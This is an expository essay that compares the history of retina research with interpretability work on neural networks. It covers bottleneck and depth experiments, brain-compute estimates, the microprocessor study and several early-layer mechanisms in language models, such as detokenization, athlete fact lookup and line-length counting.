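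The effect of depth also held for colour. Deep networks with narrow bottlenecks learned a simple, nearly linear colour code, while shallow networks with wide bottlenecks learned a highly nonlinear one. But on ImageNet, the division of labour between layers appeared only partially, and only with the tightest bottlenecks. ImageNet was a poor test because these small networks classified at most 20% of its images correctly. On a set of landscape and city scenes, where the largest networks reached 80%, the division appeared only with a single-channel bottleneck.

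A more serious challenge to the explanation is that the original experiment could not separate two effects of a narrow layer. The layer restricts the image passing forward, but it also restricts the error signal that the network learns from. This signal travels backward from the output and determines how each weight should change. In backpropagation, the standard method, it returns through the same connections that carried the image forward.

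Hanut and Kadmon (2025), in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, separated them by giving the error signal its own connections. They wrote these connections as a product of two matrices,

B = QP,

where P reduces the error to r numbers and Q spreads those numbers over the layer's units. The signal can then vary in at most r independent ways, however wide the layer is. When they restricted only the error signal and kept every layer at full width, centre-surround fields appeared. When they kept the narrow layer but sent the retina a full error signal by another route, the fields were oriented.

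This counts against the intuitive account of round filters, since a network with a narrow output learned oriented ones anyway. Hanut and Kadmon also object that there is no evidence of error signals travelling from the brain back to the retina. Lindsey and colleagues use training as a stand-in for natural selection, which weakens the objection. But natural selection doesn't send error signals through the optic nerve either, so if the round filters depend on a restricted error signal, the model no longer explains why real retinas have them. The objection matters less for artificial networks, since nearly all of them learn by backpropagation. It also doesn't apply to the effect of depth.

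Slapik tested depth without an optic nerve stage, using networks with two to five layers and colour CIFAR-10 images. The first layer of the two-layer networks had more selective units, and a simple linear classifier could read the object's category from it more accurately. Its activity was also spread over more dimensions. Slapik measured this with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

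where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. If two directions vary equally, the ratio is 2, and if one of them accounts for nearly all the variation, it is close to 1.

These results support Lindsey and colleagues, with two reservations. The statistical tests compare two-layer networks with deeper ones, so they don't show that a fifth layer simplifies the first layer more than a third layer does, or that a fiftieth would. The five-layer version also has a bottleneck, a pooling step after the first layer that reduces an image of 3,072 numbers to 1,176.

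### Which conditions hold in modern networks

If depth does simplify the first stage, the first layer of a deep network may really be as simple as it looks, which strengthens the case for starting with early layers. The history of the retina would then be a weaker warning about that layer, since much of the retina's hidden computation was found in salamanders, frogs and mice, which have less visual brain behind the eye. But the first layer would be simple only because later layers do the nonlinear computation, so it would be a poor sample of the network, which weakens the case. In the deepest model networks, the change came just one layer after the retina, and a forecast of difficulty based on the retina alone would have missed it.

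Modern networks may not meet the conditions for this effect. Most image networks have no narrow stage near the input. InceptionV1 has some narrow steps further in, but its parallel branches carry other signals past them. Its first layer contains oriented filters, as the model retina did when it had no bottleneck. In the model networks without a bottleneck, Lindsey and colleagues found that linearity peaked with a single cortical layer and did not keep rising with depth. Their model therefore gives little reason to expect that making an ordinary image network deeper will simplify its first layer.

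Transformers differ even more from the eye. The brain can't recover what the retina discards, but a transformer's later layers can still read a token's original vector from the residual stream. An early layer can therefore add a nonlinear feature without discarding its input, so it faces a much weaker trade-off between passing on information and extracting features. Some trade-off remains because all the features share a limited number of dimensions. The early Pythia units that help detect compound terms show that early layers do some nonlinear computation even when many layers follow.

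The error signal can also return along the residual stream without passing through the layers in between. This resembles the experiment in which the round fields disappeared when a full error signal bypassed the narrow layer.

None of the experiments on depth used a network with such shortcuts, and Slapik left them out to avoid confounds. Slapik conjectures that a deep language network might encode simpler structures in its first layer than a shallow one. A direct test would train transformers of different depths on the same text and measure how much of the first layer's output a linear model can predict from each token alone.

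## What the retina can tell us about the rest of a brain or network

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, used the retina to draw conclusions about the whole brain. He wanted to know how powerful a computer would have to be to match human behaviour. He started with the retina because it was one of the best understood parts of the nervous system and its function seemed "straightforward compared with the brain's other mysteries".

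Moravec assumed that each of the retina's million output fibres reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect either one, and the retina seemed to process about ten images a second. That gave

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

He put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

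If the retina does ten times as much computation as this assumes, the estimate for the brain also rises tenfold. The calculation assumes that a given volume of brain does as much computation as the same volume of retina. By Moravec's own figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion compared with 100 million), so scaling by neuron count instead would lower the estimate for the brain to 10¹². He preferred to compare sizes because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg replied that the two tissues are too different to compare by volume and preferred to count neurons.

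### Repeating the calculation with network models

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, repeated the exercise for the funder Open Philanthropy. By then, researchers knew that the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and they had trained artificial networks to predict its output. Carlsmith used two of these networks. One was an earlier version of the three-layer network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on salamander cells. The other, from Batty and colleagues (2017), was a recurrent network (one that feeds its own activity back into itself) trained on primate cells.

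Stephen Baccus, who helped develop the salamander network, described how much computation it needs in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020). Each first-layer unit takes input from 15 by 15 pixels at 40 time points. It multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, which takes 15 × 15 × 40 × 2 = 18,000 operations. There are eight types of unit at 36 by 36 positions, so the first layer needs about 187 million operations. The second layer needs about 10 million, and the last step, to a single ganglion cell, needs only about 11,000. The network repeats these steps every 10 milliseconds, so it needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second.

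Extra ganglion cells add little computation because they share the network's first two layers. A network that predicted 2,500 cells would need about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, or roughly 10⁷ per cell. Carlsmith multiplied this per-cell figure by a million cells to get 10¹³ for the retina. But a typical experiment covers only 5 to 15 cells. With ten cells per network, each cell would need 2 × 10⁹ operations per second and the retina 2 × 10¹⁵, which is 200 times as much. Carlsmith acknowledged that he had no clear way to choose the number of cells. For the recurrent network, he assumed one network per cell, which gave 10¹⁴ for the retina.

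He then scaled these figures up to the whole brain in several ways.

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the salamander network's 10¹³ | From the recurrent network's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
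| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

Carlsmith treated the network-based range of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ as only weak evidence that the brain needs that much computing power. It was unclear what these models would look like at the scale of a whole retina, and he was wary of relying on a few studies that he had not examined in depth. The models might also use far more computation than the retina's job requires. The amount they use depends on choices such as input size, and nobody had shown that an accurate model needs to be so large. Image classifiers used a similar amount of computation to name the objects in larger, colour pictures.

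The new figures are also for a different task. Moravec estimated the computation needed to detect edges and motion, whereas the networks predict when cells fire. Carlsmith doubted that the functions missing from the older estimate could account for the whole increase of four to five orders of magnitude. But the network figures could also be too low, because the models covered a narrow range of stimuli and the rest of the brain may do more computation per neuron than the retina does. A separate method, based mainly on counting signals at synapses, gave him a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough.

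Two decades of research on the retina therefore did not narrow the estimate for the brain. The scaling factor alone varies 1,000-fold, and a perfect model of the retina would not reduce that uncertainty, because the right factor depends on what the rest of the brain does. These figures also measure the computation needed to run a model, which can be very different from the effort needed to explain it.

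### What retina researchers expect of the rest of the brain

Carlsmith also asked retina researchers how far their findings generalize. Markus Meister told Open Philanthropy that the retina is not particularly simplistic compared with other neural circuits. It has intricate wiring and probably uses almost every known neurotransmitter. He was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to set an upper limit on how hard the brain would be to simulate. Some cells in the cortex need a more powerful model than retinal cells do, but he thought this would only about double the computation.

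Meister nevertheless expected the inner parts of the brain to be harder to understand. An experimenter who studies the retina controls its input and knows that its output matters. Someone recording from the hippocampus, deep in the brain, can't easily tell which aspects of the firing matter.

E.J. Chichilnisky told Open Philanthropy that researchers discover in the brain what they learned about the retina 20 to 40 years earlier. His example was the importance of differences between cell types, which retina researchers recognized a couple of decades ago and cortex researchers only more recently. He considers the retina a very reasonable default guide to what researchers will need to understand elsewhere, though he acknowledged that a retina expert is biased in its favour. The lesson in his example came from the revised account of the retina. Someone who had generalized from the older account,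 which treated the retina mainly as a filter, would have underestimated what the cortex does.

Baccus thought that the cortex probably performs many computations like those of the retina, such as adapting to changes in its input. But he told Open Philanthropy that a cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs, and that regions of the cortex send many signals back to one another. He suspected that this feedback might be the trickiest difference, because it could make the exact timing of spikes important. Models that average firing over 10 milliseconds would then be inadequate. He said "maybe" when asked whether cortical neurons would take about as much computation to model as retinal ones.

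Recordings from the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing, support some of this caution. Carlsmith describes a 2019 experiment by Cadena and colleagues on 307 neurons in monkeys. The image could explain more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of these neurons, and in those it explained about 28% on average. A model based on an image-classification network captured about half of that explainable variation. That accuracy is within the range D'Agostino and colleagues later reported for retinal models, so the larger problem in the cortex was how much of the firing did not depend on the image. Other experiments found that activity in the mouse visual cortex also reflects the animal's movements and where it thinks it is in a virtual maze.

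This obstacle, which is part of what makes the inner brain hard to study, largely disappears in artificial networks. A deep unit's activation in an ordinary image classifier depends only on the image and the weights, and researchers know both. Anyone who predicts that deep layers will be hard to explain therefore needs a different reason.

Carlsmith also pointed out a possible selection effect. Researchers may have managed to model only the systems that simple models can explain, so simple models may fail on the rest. But researchers may also have started with the sense organs because their inputs and outputs are easier to measure, and then the remaining systems need not be more complex. Success in modeling the sense organs is compatible with both explanations.

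### The argument from the retina to artificial networks

The history of retina research also suggests a warning for interpretability. Neuroscientists believed they broadly understood the first stage of vision, and their usual tests could not have revealed what they were missing. Interpretability researchers use similar tests on artificial networks, so their results on early layers may be misleading too. This is an argument by analogy, and each step is open to objection.

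By 1966, specialists already knew of important exceptions to the popular summary of the retina, even though the retina looked well understood to textbook writers and to outsiders such as Moravec. A popular summary of InceptionV1 could likewise leave out the Circuits team's caveats, because they are much harder to remember than the idea that early layers detect edges and later ones detect objects. This objection still leaves a milder warning, that a popular summary can be much simpler than the research behind it.

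Some of the available stimuli could reveal the error. The moving objects that Lettvin and colleagues used in 1959 could, although white noise and uniform flicker could not. Neuroscientists could have tested every cell they recorded with more varied stimuli, but they had little reason to while the standard ones seemed to work.

Tests on natural scenes would have helped, but Baccus pointed out to Open Philanthropy that a model with a high accuracy score may match the retina's overall response very well and still miss a tiger in the bushes. Suppose a recording covers 10,000 moments and the cell's firing has a variance of 1. A tiger appears in ten of those moments and adds three spikes each time. A model that predicts everything except the tiger has a total squared error of 10 × 3² = 90, out of a total variation of 10,000. It explains 99.1% of the variance but misses the tiger every time. A score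 for how well a list of features reconstructs a layer's activity has the same weakness, which matters if the dangerous behaviour researchers hope to catch is rare.

Writers in neuroscience and interpretability accept that the two fields use similar methods. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 paper on using neuroscience to make AI safer, describes both fields as studying complex systems built for performance rather than transparency. The essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, written by a neuroscientist, calls mechanistic interpretability "LLM neuroscience, no more, no less". Ablating a unit in a network is like damaging part of a brain, and measuring the unit's response to curves at every angle is like showing gratings to a cat. An experimenter who varies only the angle will learn how the unit responds to angles but may miss everything else that drives it.

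The retina least resembles an image network in the network's first layer. Neuroscientists had to guess that a ganglion cell applies one weighted sum and one fixed curve, and for many cells they were wrong. A first-layer unit does this by design, and anyone can read its weights. The same mistake becomes possible only a few layers later, where a unit adds up rectified signals from earlier units, much as a Y cell does. The weights still determine the unit's response exactly, but a short label such as "curve detector" is a guess about a long calculation, and it can be wrong in the same way as "filter" was for many ganglion cells.

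*From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019) applied interpretability methods to a three-layer network trained to predict retinal ganglion cells' responses to natural scenes. For each of several classic stimuli, the researchers identified which units contributed most to the network's response and reduced the network to a small circuit of those units. The resulting mechanisms agreed with earlier research on the retina, and one of them was a new hypothesis. So these methods can uncover computations that a simple filter would miss. But decades of experiments had already identified which stimuli to use, and the study did not test whether the same methods would have found them.

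### Complete access and endless inputs

The strongest objection to the analogy is that artificial networks are much easier to examine. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) notes that he can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as he likes, whereas a neuroscientist can record from only a limited number of cells. The conference report *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) adds that researchers can freeze and reset a language model and run far more tests on it than on any animal.

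Image networks also reuse exactly the same weights across an image. A convolutional layer that applies 64 filters at 112 by 112 positions produces about 800,000 outputs, but it has only 64 sets of weights to explain. According to a reader's summary of Olah's essay, also titled *Interpretability Vs Neuroscience*, this sharing can reduce the number of distinct neurons in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more, so researchers can study all of them. The retina also repeats its cell types across the image, but researchers have to work out which cells belong to which type.

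Another advantage is that a trained network normally gives the same response to the same picture, so any error in a description's predictions is a fault in the description. Neuroscientists could mistake such an error for random variation in the cell. Researchers still have to investigate these errors, and the Circuits team never fully explained the part of the curve detector's output that curves did not account for.

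Even with complete access, nobody can test every input. Chichilnisky told Open Philanthropy that showing a retina all possible stimuli would take lifetimes. Faster hardware hardly changes the problem for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible texts 20 tokens long, and a computer that tested a billion every second would need about 10⁷⁷ years.

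Reading the weights avoids this problem for a single unit, because one formula covers every input. In a chain of layers, each rectified unit is either on or off, and the network computes a different weighted sum for each combination of on and off units. Two units allow up to four combinations, ten allow up to 1,024, and the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers would allow up to 2¹⁰⁵⁶, or about 10³¹⁸, even if each appeared at only one position. Many of these combinations can never occur, but far too many remain to list, so a researcher has to summarize them, and the summary can leave out something important.

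Access to the weights makes it easier to look for such omissions. Researchers can adapt the Circuits team's method of constructing images that excite a unit to search for images that excite a curve detector without containing a curve. Neuroscientists can now do something similar using artificial networks. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which images designed with a network made neurons in a monkey's visual area V4 fire more than natural images do. If such a search finds a counterexample, the description is wrong or incomplete. Finding none makes the description more credible but doesn't prove it, because the search covers only some of the possible images.

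### The microprocessor test

If complete access were enough, neuroscientists' methods should work on a machine people can examine completely. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so a simulation could reproduce each transistor's state. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

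Jonas and Kording knew how the chip works, so they could check whether standard analyses would lead to the explanation that computer science students learn. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. It adds numbers with circuits made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled transistors in a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked whether each of three video games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as an adder, that one game happens to need and the others do not, but a naive researcher might conclude that a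 transistor needed only by Donkey Kong is specific to that game.

Analyzing the wiring was more informative but also misleading. It sorted the transistors into several types, some of which matched real roles such as storing a digital state. Yet the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected a mix of local and wider wiring. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information. *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020), a paper on tinnitus research, adds that the results looked strikingly like those from real brains. A method can therefore produce familiar and plausible findings without explaining the system.

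As with the retina, the choice of inputs was part of the problem. Jonas and Kording suggested that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. An interpretability researcher can often come close to this by choosing inputs that differ in only one respect. This makes ablation more useful, but the researcher still has to know which difference to test.

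*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* argues that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain or a trained network. Engineers deliberately keep a chip's levels separate, so a game designer never has to think about transistors, and there is little reason for any one transistor to track anything in the game. Training instead adjusts all of a network's weights gradually to improve its overall performance. The essay suggests that this ties the network's inner parts more closely to the outside world, which would explain why researchers keep finding neurons that respond to particular people and units that respond to particular concepts. The essay offers this as a guess, but it fits the evidence that the same methods find more meaningful units in networks than in the chip.

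The reply is a good defence of the search for features, but it gives less support to claims that researchers have understood them. Ganglion cells also respond reliably to things in the outside world, such as spots of light, and those responses misled researchers. The essay itself accepts that we have no mechanistic explanation of brains or language models as clear as the one for how a key starts an engine.

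The chip study also matters less for explanations based on reading weights. None of the failed analyses built up an algorithm from known parts, as the Circuits team did with curve detectors. Jonas and Kording suggest that researchers understand part of a system when they can replace it with an artificial part, and the team's hand-built curve detectors come close to that standard. But a student who reads a chip's circuit diagram already knows what an adder and a register are. Researchers have such concepts for edges and curves, but they may not have them for a computation deep in a language model.

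The same chip shows that copying a system's parts without knowing what they do can take a lot of computation. Carlsmith cites a simulation of the 6502's transistors that ran at about a thousand steps per second on a computer running at about a billion, so each simulated step took roughly a million of the computer's own. A program that carried out the chip's instructions directly could do the same job with far less computation. This is another reason to doubt that the computation needed to predict every spike in the retina measures how much useful work the retina does.

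### How much weight the analogy can bear

The retina is a single case, and simple accounts of other circuits have lasted better. Carlsmith describes a group of about 30 neurons that produces rhythms in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives. Fairly simple models reproduce these rhythms well, and very different settings of the neurons produce much the same behaviour. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, said most models fail to capture its smooth transitions between modes of operation. So a model can fit each mode and still miss how the circuit moves between them.

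Lessons from the retina may not carry over to artificial networks. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue that reverse engineering is not a single method, and that attempts to reverse engineer a substance are not a safe guide to attempts on a computational system. Comparing the retina with an artificial network avoids part of this problem because both process images, but the retina evolved and the network was trained. Researchers therefore can't use the analogy to estimate how often early-layer results in artificial networks are wrong. They can use it to identify one way those results could be wrong, and check for it by testing an explanation on inputs unlike the ones that suggested it.

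Even if an early layer passed every such test, we might learn little from it about the rest of the network. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah describes CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Its early layers contain many of the same features as other vision models' early layers. Near the output, his team found very different units, of a kind researchers had previously seen only in human brains. Networks with similar early layers can have very different later ones, so we can't tell from the early layers alone what the later ones are like.

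## What the early layers of language models do

A language model's first layers are often described as cleaning up the input. Before text reaches the model, a tokenizer splits it into tokens based on how often strings of letters occur, not on what they mean. The word "table" can arrive as one token or as "ta" followed by "ble". The model has to rejoin such pieces before it can use the word. Researchers call this detokenization, and it happens mostly in early layers. If early layers did nothing else, they would fit the old view of the retina as a stage that prepares the signal for difficult processing elsewhere.

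### Joining "po" and "or" into "poor"

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced step by step how Llama 2-7B, a model with 32 layers, joins the pieces of a split word. They took words that the tokenizer normally leaves whole and forced a split, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", so they could use the model's response to the whole word as the correct answer. Researchers usually number layers from zero, so layer 1 below is the second layer.

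1. The residual stream at the second token starts as the standard vector for "or", which is the same in "poor" as in "error".
2. In layer 1, attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer, each with its own weights) carry a signal from the position of "po" to the position of "or".
3. The MLP in layer 1 combines that signal with the vector for "or".
4. The next few layers add to the result. By layer 30, the vector at "or" points in nearly the same direction as the one the model produces for the single token "poor".

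The similarity between those two vectors is 0.91, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The joining doesn't always work. "Error", split into "err" and "or", reaches only 0.48, and such failures affect the model's output. In the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched the one it made for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. When the researchers split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started the word "draft" or "diet".

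To find out which components do the work, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching, which copies one component's output from one run of the model into another. They took a successful split and a failed one, patched from the first into the second, and measured

share of gap closed = (c − c₀) / (c₁ − c₀).

Here c is the similarity between the patched run and the successful word. It was about 0.43 on average without a patch (c₀) and about 0.95 in the successful run (c₁). In pairs with the same last piece, such as "poor" and "error", patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap between c₀ and c₁, raising the similarity to about 0.71. A comparable patch closed only 6% of the gap in ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the large effect is specific to joining word pieces.

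When two words share the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", the attention output is nearly identical. Patching it closed just 1% of the gap, compared with 53% for patching the MLP output. So attention carries information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. The attention signal points very slightly toward the whole word's vector, with a similarity of about 0.05 in the most important heads.

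This account refines earlier work. Busigin and Pinter credit Kaplan and colleagues (2025) with showing that a representation of the whole word becomes readable at its last token in early to middle layers, which Kaplan and colleagues described as retrieval from an inner vocabulary. Feucht and colleagues (2024) had found that the last position of a multi-token word loses information about the preceding tokens in early layers, which they called token erasure. So later layers can't always read an early signal back from the residual stream at that position.

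Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP does not retrieve words from a list. When they gradually scaled its output from zero to normal strength, the similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, without the jump they would expect from retrieval. But they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it. Retrieval from a list could therefore also give a smooth curve, so the question remains open.

The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models tested, but the number of layers varied. Models whose attention uses the distance between tokens did most of the joining within one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. Longer words also took more layers. Llama 2 had closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six. In the longer words, the middle pieces relayed information from the first piece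 to the last.

So even joining the pieces of a split word takes a nonlinear computation spread over several components. Testing these components one at a time can underestimate their effect. One attention head closed 17% of the gap and two others together closed 7%, but all three together closed 39%. The explanation also covers only whole heads and MLPs, not how the weights inside the MLP turn "po" and "or" into "poor". The method leaves out most names because it needs a single-token version of each word for comparison.

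### Removing and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) propose four stages for the whole network, the first of which is joining. They studied models from five families (Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi) with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, they deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining, and compared the output with the original model's.

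The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token when a layer was deleted or two layers were swapped. Both changes did little harm in the middle layers, where swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, was catastrophic in every model and made its predictions very uncertain.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
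|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Severe damage from deletion, and attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up meaning that depends on context | Classifiers read word meanings best from middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Units that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Units that suppress tokens multiply near the end |

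Some of the evidence for the first stage comes from an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, which carries information from the earlier pieces of a long word, such as "refurbishments", to its last piece. The head attends most strongly to the first piece and does not show this pattern for unrelated tokens. On average, attention also concentrates on nearby tokens in early layers and spreads out with depth.

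The deletion results are weaker evidence of what a layer computes, because removing even a simple layer can cause severe damage if every later layer depends on its output. Lad and colleagues infer from the damage that the first layer extends the token's starting vector and depends only on the current token. That fits Llama 2, where information from the first word piece arrives in layer 1, but it does not hold for every model. They also warn that the boundaries between stages are approximate, one layer can contribute to several stages, and individual tokens may follow different paths.

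### Looking up an athlete's sport

Names are harder than ordinary words, because a first name or surname alone rarely identifies a person. In December 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an attempt to explain, neuron by neuron, how early layers look up facts about people. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football, using about 1,500 athletes. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model should continue with "basketball".

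Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the athlete's first name to the position of the surname. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then look up the sport from the combined signal, and after layer 6, a weighted sum of the residual stream at the surname is enough to read off the sport. Attention heads in middle and late layers carry this information to the end of the prompt. With almost everything else removed, the five MLPs, fed only the sum of the two name signals, gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

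These MLPs have to do something nonlinear. Suppose the model gave each first and last name a basketball score and added each person's two scores. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same combined score as Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because both pairs contain the same four names. If both real players scored above some threshold, at least one of the invented players would too.

The simplest solution would be a set of neurons that each detect a combination of names, such as

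y = max(0, is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1),

which is positive only when both names are present. Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this idea, and all three failed:

- The five MLPs should work in parallel, since each neuron reads the names directly. But cutting the connections between MLPs clearly lowered performance, especially connections from layer 2.
- The same neurons should supply every fact about one person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another.
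- The neurons that feed the sport to later heads should detect the combination themselves. For the typical neuron, its own nonlinear step accounted for only about 23% of the effect, so earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

For the third test, the team measured how much a neuron's activity E depends on the two names occurring together:

E(both names) − E(first name only) − E(surname only) + E(neither).

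A neuron that fires only for the full name scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. One that adds its responses to the two names scores 0, and one that fires for either name scores −1.

Their second hypothesis was that the model finds an athlete's sport in two steps. The first MLPs would scramble each name into an almost unique code, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer had similar representations, and later MLPs would look up the sport for each code. A purely scrambled code contains no information about the sport, so a classifier trained on some athletes should do no better than chance on others until the lookup begins. Instead, the classifier's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, although there was a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, whereas pure scrambling would treat both the same way.

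The data fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the early MLPs scramble names but also add some information about the sport. The MLP outputs had lost 60% to 70% of the additive structure of the two names. But the team found this version extremely hard to test, because it is consistent with almost any gradual change across the layers.

One neuron in layer 5 initially seemed to have a clear role, unlike most of the others. It fired more for baseball players than for other athletes, and replacing its output with its average value raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on Wikipedia text, it also fired for "External" in "External links" and for "goal" in "goalkeeping". The label "baseball neuron" describes it well on a list of athletes but less well elsewhere, much as "centre-surround filter" described some ganglion cells well only under certain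 stimuli.

The researchers considered their main goal a failure after about six or seven person-months of work. Their best explanation for the failure is that the task is mostly memorization. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett plays baseball, so the calculation need not contain any meaningful intermediate steps. Small networks they trained to memorize arbitrary labels for pairs of numbers were no easier to explain, even though the researchers knew everything those networks had to store. They could not rule out that a better explanation exists. They had also studied only 1,500 facts in layers with a total of about 50,000 neurons, which left many possible explanations open.

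The tools located the lookup in these early layers but could not explain it. The obstacle was memorization rather than depth, so a later circuit that follows a general rule could be easier to explain. The effort spent on these layers is therefore a poor guide to the effort needed for others.

Later work has made progress on parts of the problem. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied how models produce facts such as the country where the Colosseum stands, and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the correct answer. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) instead constructed MLPs that store a given set of facts. The Circuits team also built curve detectors by hand, but it copied an algorithm it had already found in InceptionV1. Trained models may store facts differently from the constructed MLPs, and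 Dugan and colleagues describe the mechanisms in trained models as still unclear. None of this work explains how the neurons in those five layers recognize a particular athlete.

### Counting the characters in a line

Researchers at Anthropic had much more success with a different early computation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. A person can do this easily by looking at the edge of the page, but the model receives only tokens, which carry no explicit character counts and no mark for that edge.

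In one of their examples, the earlier lines imply a limit of 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight remain, so the model should start a new line. To do this, it has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the limit from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet produced. On test passages with limits from 15 to 150 characters, it placed the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

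The count is already present in the first two layers. After layer 1, a weighted sum of the residual stream accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the count (R² = 0.985). But when the researchers averaged the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than the straight line that this good fit would suggest. Six directions captured 95% of the curve's variation. Ten features from a tool related to the sparse autoencoder each covered one stretch of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters, just as separate curve detectors in InceptionV1 cover stretches of a loop.

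A toy version in two dimensions shows why a curve is useful. Suppose each character turns an arrow by 2 degrees, so that a count of 42 points to 84 degrees and a limit of 50 points to 100. An attention head can compare two arrows by how well they line up, which is the cosine of the angle between them. If the head first turns the count by 16 degrees, its match with the limit is

cos(84° + 16° − 100°) = cos 0° = 1.

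At a count of 20, the match is cos(40° + 16° − 100°), or about 0.72. The match peaks when eight characters remain, whatever the limit. If the model stored each number only as a length along a line, the head could only multiply the two lengths, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking at a particular distance from the edge. The model's curve has more dimensions than this circle, which lets it distinguish nearby counts better.

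Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that compare the current character count with the line's limit. Their weights rotate the curve for the count until it lines up, with a small offset, with the curve for the limit. A single head's output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates all the distances that matter. Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single weighted sum can largely determine whether the word fits.

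The first two layers compute the number of characters since the last line break. Each token's starting vector already contains the token's length. Attention heads in layer 0 attend to the last line break when it is near and spread their attention over recent tokens when it is farther back. Each head thereby roughly estimates the number of tokens since the break, multiplies it by an average of about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across layers 0 and 1 reach 0.97. In this model, then, the first layer does more than extend the current token's vector, and it uses text well beyond the last few tokens.

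Several experiments support this explanation. Deleting the six directions in an early layer greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. When the researchers replaced the part of the signal that encodes a count of 42 with the average signal for other counts, the model changed its prediction about the line break. These results are stronger evidence than the high R², because a classifier can detect information that the model never uses.

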